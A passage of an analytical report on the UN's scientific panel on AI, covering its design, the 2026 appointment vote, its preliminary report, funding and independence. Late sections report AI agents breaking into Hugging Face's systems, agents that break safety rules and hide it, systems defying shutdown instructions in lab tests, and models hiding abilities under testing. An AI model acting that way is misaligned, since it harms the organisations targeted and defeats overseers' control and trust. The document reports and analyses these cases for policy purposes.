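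Because of these omissions, no government can hold up the panel's report. A yearly report would be impossible if 193 delegations had to approve every line. But the omissions also mean that no government has committed itself to anything the panel writes.

In April 2025, Morse and colleagues had responded to the zero draft with a plan meant to avoid this drawback without making the panel as slow as the IPCC. The General Assembly would elect 40 states to an advisory council for three years. An expert committee of 15 to 20 people, none with direct ties to industry or government, would write the annual report, drawing on four working groups. Each group would have another 15 to 20 experts, and the four would cover capabilities and risks, impacts, access to AI, and sustainable development. The working groups would report every six months, and up to three members of each could have industry ties,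 so that the panel had current information.

The council would then approve the annual report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. The experts' wording would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it. A dissenting state could record its objection in a footnote. Morse and colleagues took the idea of a council from organizations in two other highly technical fields, the International Civil Aviation Organization, which has a council of 36 states, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has a board of 35.

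Under the Oxford plan, approving a report would take 27 of 40 votes, so at least 14 governments would have to oppose a report to block it. The larger weakness is that 27 governments could also overrule the scientists, because the plan has no equivalent of the IPCC's rule that changes to a summary must match the underlying report. They could, for example, rewrite a finding they disliked on whether AI is destroying jobs. A rule like the IPCC's would fix this, and the plan would still be much faster than line-by-line consensus. The plan would also have spread the work over 75 to 100 experts, compared with 40 on the UN panel.

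Eight months earlier, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) had proposed two tracks in the Carnegie Endowment paper *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. One was a slow UN process that would involve governments and cover a wide range of AI issues. The other was a separate body, led by independent scientists, that would report every year on the risks of advanced AI alone. The paper suggested that the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD or the International Science Council could host this body. Trager was also a core contributor to it.

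They separated the two partly because of scope. Many countries, including China and France, worry at least as much about missing the benefits of AI as about its dangers, and a UN report that ignored that concern would lose their support. Ireland's representative had already complained that the interim Bletchley report was "excessively negative". But a broader report takes longer to write and gives governments more to disagree about. Pouget and colleagues warned against a purely scientist-led process at the UN, which might dilute the material on risk and still not win governments' commitment.

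The panel that the Assembly created a year later is close to what Pouget and colleagues warned against, since it has a broad scope and a yearly deadline, but governments take no part in the drafting. The International AI Safety Report has continued, so there are now two tracks, but experts lead both. The slow intergovernmental process that was supposed to win governments' support does not exist. Pouget and colleagues did concede that copying the IPCC might be too ambitious because intergovernmental bodies have become so gridlocked, and the 2025 negotiation suggests they were right.

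### The vote of February 2026

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the 40 places, according to a statement by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. ITU, UNESCO and the digital office reviewed the candidates. Negotiators had removed all three bodies from the secretariat clause.

The Assembly met on 12 February 2026 to appoint the people Guterres had chosen, and the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly voted 117 to 2 in favour, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The other 72 member states did not record a vote. Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews that China, Russia and America's European allies were among those in favour.

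The American representative objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

The objection is wrong about the panel, which cannot regulate anything and is not even allowed to recommend a policy. It fits the Global Dialogue a little better, because the co-chairs of its 2027 meeting are to hold consultations among governments on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI, though these would not bind anyone.

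Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77, regretted that anyone had called a vote on such an important matter. In its full statement, the Group of 77 (2026) supported Guterres's list and credited him with seeking broad geographical representation. Spain, also speaking for Costa Rica, replied that AI makes states depend on one another and requires governance frameworks that none of them can build alone. This was unlikely to reassure the United States, which had complained that the UN was moving into governance. Spain also offered to host the panel's first meeting in person.

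The United States had raised no such objection in August, when it let the resolution pass by consensus, though it was willing to vote alone that day. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that at the same meeting it demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against. The panel's mandate did not change between August and February. The list of names was new, and "as currently constituted" may refer to it, but the United States' argument was about the mandate.

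The appointments went ahead despite the vote, and the members' terms began the same day. The vote could still affect the panel's access to information, because the leading American developers hold much of what the panel would need to know, and their government has now said on the record that the panel should not exist in this form.

Ukraine abstained for a different reason. It supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee, who, according to Ukraine's representative, helped to manage a large state-owned bank. The Assembly was voting on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not oppose one name without opposing the other 39.

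The Assembly had not given the new members procedures for writing reports, using evidence or handling differences of opinion. The United Kingdom voted with the majority, but its representative urged the members to agree on such procedures and publish them.

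## What the UN panel has published and how independent it is

The 40 members first met on 3 March 2026, less than three weeks after the vote. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, they elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Ressa is a journalist from the Philippines who co-founded the news site Rappler and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had four months to prepare a report for the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. They met in person once, for three days, and held more than 60 meetings online, then published their *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. According to a United Nations transcript, Guterres introduced it to the press with both co-chairs on video. In a press release, the panel (2026) promised a first comprehensive report in 2027. The second Dialogue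 will take place in New York in May of that year.

The IPCC took about as long to get from an approved outline to a list of authors for its latest volume on physical science. The UN panel saved time partly by leaving consultation until later. Its account of its methods mentions no outside review of drafts and describes the report as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts".

The report shows signs of haste. According to its summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945, but the summary doesn't name a country. The chapter on the economy gives the figure as roughly 60% since 1940, for the United States. The list of 386 references includes several works twice. These mistakes don't change any conclusions, but outside reviewers would probably have caught them.

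### What the preliminary report found

The report covers seven domains: the science of AI; its uses in fields such as health and farming; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture and child safety; and governance. Much of it concerns who controls the technology. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. The panel concludes that private firms make many of the decisions about safeguards and access, while most governments depend on systems they cannot build or inspect.

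Governments also have trouble finding out what these systems can do. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Once models nearly always pass a test, it no longer shows which one is better. Models may also recognise a test and hide a dangerous ability. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own products, and government experts mostly see the results that companies choose to share. The panel writes that assurance of safety therefore depends largely on "developer goodwill".

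The panel finds that AI has real benefits, but that they depend heavily on how people use it. It describes an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. In mathematics practice, students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than students without AI, and those with a tutoring version that gave hints did 127% better. But the students who had used the ordinary chatbot underperformed in a later test, which suggests that they had learned less than their practice scores indicated. Language can also limit the benefits. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, translation software has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

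The panel calls the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma": if they act now, they must rely on weak evidence, but better evidence may come too late. The panel credits this idea to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, and cites that report for several other important claims, so a minister who reads the same warning in both should not count it as two independent findings.

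The panel also lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. This list may be more useful than the findings to a small ministry that hears confident predictions from every side. One area is employment, where American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI have seen a relative fall of about 15%, but Danish data show almost no effect. Economic forecasts vary even more. By one estimate AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, while in one scenario of full automation output grows tenfold and wages fall sharply. The panel also does not know how likely AI is to help someone start a pandemic, or whether the more than 40 types of governance instrument it counted work in practice.

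The panel's mandate requires it to be policy-relevant without prescribing policy, but it sometimes does prescribe policy. It writes that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems, and that the most urgent shift in governance is from moderating content to regulating the systems behind it. The IPCC does not allow its authors to make recommendations of this kind.

The panel also writes favourably about two possible UN projects. It says a Global Fund on AI, which Guterres proposed, "may help" countries to pool resources, and it calls a UN platform "one promising option" for talks among developers, governments and scientists. The wording is mild, but Guterres chose the panel's members, and such passages lend some support to the American complaint that the UN is moving into AI governance. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, but UN's Vision Entrenches It*,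 in Tech Policy Press, argues that the fund might not reduce the dependence the panel warns about, because a country could build its own data centres and still rely on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models.

### Broad consensus and the military exclusion

The preliminary report represents a "broad consensus" among the panel's members, none of whom has to endorse every point. The disclaimer describes their agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous". Because no single member could block a sentence, this arrangement helps explain how 40 people finished a report in four months.

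The panel describes disagreements in the published research, as with the employment data, but records none among its own members, so readers cannot tell which findings some members rejected or how many did. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues criticise this in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, published by Tech Policy Press, and write that a first report should have explained how the panel settles its text when there is no consensus. The omission matters most for predictions about losing control of AI, on which researchers disagree strongly. The Oxford plan of 2025 would have let dissenting governments add a footnote, and the panel could offer its members the same option without much delay.

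The panel also leaves out military AI, as resolution 79/325 requires. It interprets this to exclude chemical and biological risks that concern the military domain. It still covers misuse by terrorists or other private groups, so it can ask whether a model would help a small group make a pathogen. It cannot ask whether the model would help a state's weapons programme, although the model might give both the same help.

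Software flaws raise the same difficulty. The panel describes how Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It discusses what this means for companies, criminals and critical infrastructure, but not what an army might do with such a model.

### The brief of September 2026

In July the panel named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments as likely subjects for its thematic briefs. It then chose a more urgent subject for its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which it published on 21 September. Between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a repost of a UN News article.

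The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" to have it ready while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. The IPCC could not have produced it so quickly under any of its procedures, even the one for technical papers. The panel had no right to see OpenAI's records, so it presumably relied on what the companies and outside researchers had disclosed.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, gives its main conclusions. Bengio said researchers had long named three conditions that could together lead to a loss of control: an AI system has a goal its developers did not intend, it is capable of pursuing that goal, and its environment allows it to. In this incident, all three came together outside a laboratory. The panel's immediate lesson is that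 people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel is more worried about training, because today's methods can produce agents that pursue their own goals, deliberately break safety rules and hide what they did.

The panel separates what happened from what might happen later. It neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as a sign that AI will remain controllable. Elsewhere, the press release more dramatically describes the traditional model of safeguarding as "unravelling". A single incident could not support that claim, but the brief also draws on wider research into agents that pursue unintended goals.

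The brief also updated the panel's evidence. In July the panel had cited laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. By September it could cite a real-world case. If the panel published only an annual report, it would have had to wait until 2027 to assess that case. The brief also suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", which at the UN usually means joint action by states against threats to peace. This raises a question of scope, because the panel cannot take the idea very far without discussing military matters.

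### Who pays for the panel and who runs its secretariat

The secretariat names four donors in the preliminary report: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the philanthropic organisation that eBay's founder set up. It says the panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without them. No technology company is on the list, although Chatham House reported in 2025 that some of the money might come from such firms.

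Tucker and colleagues object that the report does not give the amounts donated, and that naming donors is not the same as managing their influence. This is fair, because a list of names does not show whether the Omidyar Network Fund paid for one meeting or for most of the year's work. The UN could publish the amounts without changing how the panel works.

The donors became a bigger issue in September. Four days after the brief on OpenAI's agents, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed, and named OpenAI and Anthropic in the headline. Ahmed also reported that the UN has acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Acknowledging a conflict is not admitting that money changed a finding, but donors with a stake in an AI company could gain or lose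 from what the panel writes about it. Such a conflict could make the panel too gentle with a company, or too harsh if the donor had backed a rival.

Oweke explains that states had wanted a working group of UN agencies to support the panel. But according to the report's page on the secretariat, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the work under its head, Amandeep Singh Gill. The office's staff also handle fundraising and communications. Other UN bodies supplied nine rapporteurs, including staff from ITU, UNESCO and the human rights office. One came from the Department of Peace Operations, which is unexpected because the panel is not allowed to discuss military AI.

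Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting. They answer to the panel on the substance and language of the text, and to their university on administrative matters. In principle, this keeps the digital office from influencing the wording, but that office also raises the panel's money and presents its work to the public. In the July press release, Gill called the realities in the report "independently verified". This overstates what the panel did, because it reviewed existing research and did not verify anything itself.

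### The members' interests and the companies' evidence

The main safeguard the panel cites is its members' legal status as UN "experts on mission". Each member has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The panel also says it had full discretion over the report's content, and the resolution gives governments no vote on the text. This answers one of Tucker and colleagues' two questions, whether governments filter the text as they do with IPCC summaries. Their other question, whether the panel sets its own agenda, is harder to answer, because the panel plans its own briefs but also "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States".

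Panel members promise to refuse instructions, but that promise does not cover salaries or shares, and the UN does not have to publish what members disclose about their salaries or shares. CTV News identified two members who work for American technology companies. Joëlle Barral is a senior director of research and engineering at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse is a principal research scientist at a Microsoft laboratory that applies AI to sustainability, humanitarian work and health.

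The panel needs some members who know the newest systems from the inside. The report's first example of AI's benefits in science is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts protein structures. AlphaFold would appear on almost anyone's list, and nothing suggests that Barral put it there, but readers cannot check this because the report does not say whether members step aside when the panel discusses their employers.

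Interests outside the industry matter too. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists Bengio as co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. Such an organisation may find it easier to raise money when the public worries about AI. Ressa's news site competes for readers with AI systems that summarise the news, and the report warns that such systems may affect journalism's finances. Neither interest is secret or improper, but a conflict of interest policy that covered only people from technology companies would miss both.

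A bigger limit on the panel's independence may be where its evidence comes from. Its account of Mythos relies mainly on Anthropic's own publications. One figure comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and used the model to look for flaws. Mozilla's security fixes rose from between 20 and 30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. The panel cites the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for the limits that companies place on releasing dangerous models, and it notes that nobody outside the companies verifies the thresholds. It is open about this weakness but can do little about it without a right to companies' data, and even a panel with no members from industry would have had to use the same documents.

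In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, published in Tech Policy Press two weeks after the report, Eryk Salvaggio objects that the panel's definition of AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act" leaves out the people who build them. He traces the omission to Bengio's concern with existential risk, and argues that warnings about a terrifyingly powerful technology work as free advertising for the companies that sell it.

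Salvaggio is right about the definition, and a passage on flattery has the same fault. The panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy" to prolong conversations, which leaves out the companies that trained them. But elsewhere the panel repeatedly holds developers responsible. It writes that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable", and that teaching people about AI is no substitute for developers' responsibility. Salvaggio's point about advertising also fits the September brief poorly, since few companies would want to advertise that their agents had broken into another firm's systems.

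Guterres is stepping down as Secretary-General after ten years, as Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues note in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026). His successor will take over responsibility for the panel's staff. If the Assembly keeps the present rules, whoever is Secretary-General when the members' terms end in February 2029 will draw up the next list of 40 names.
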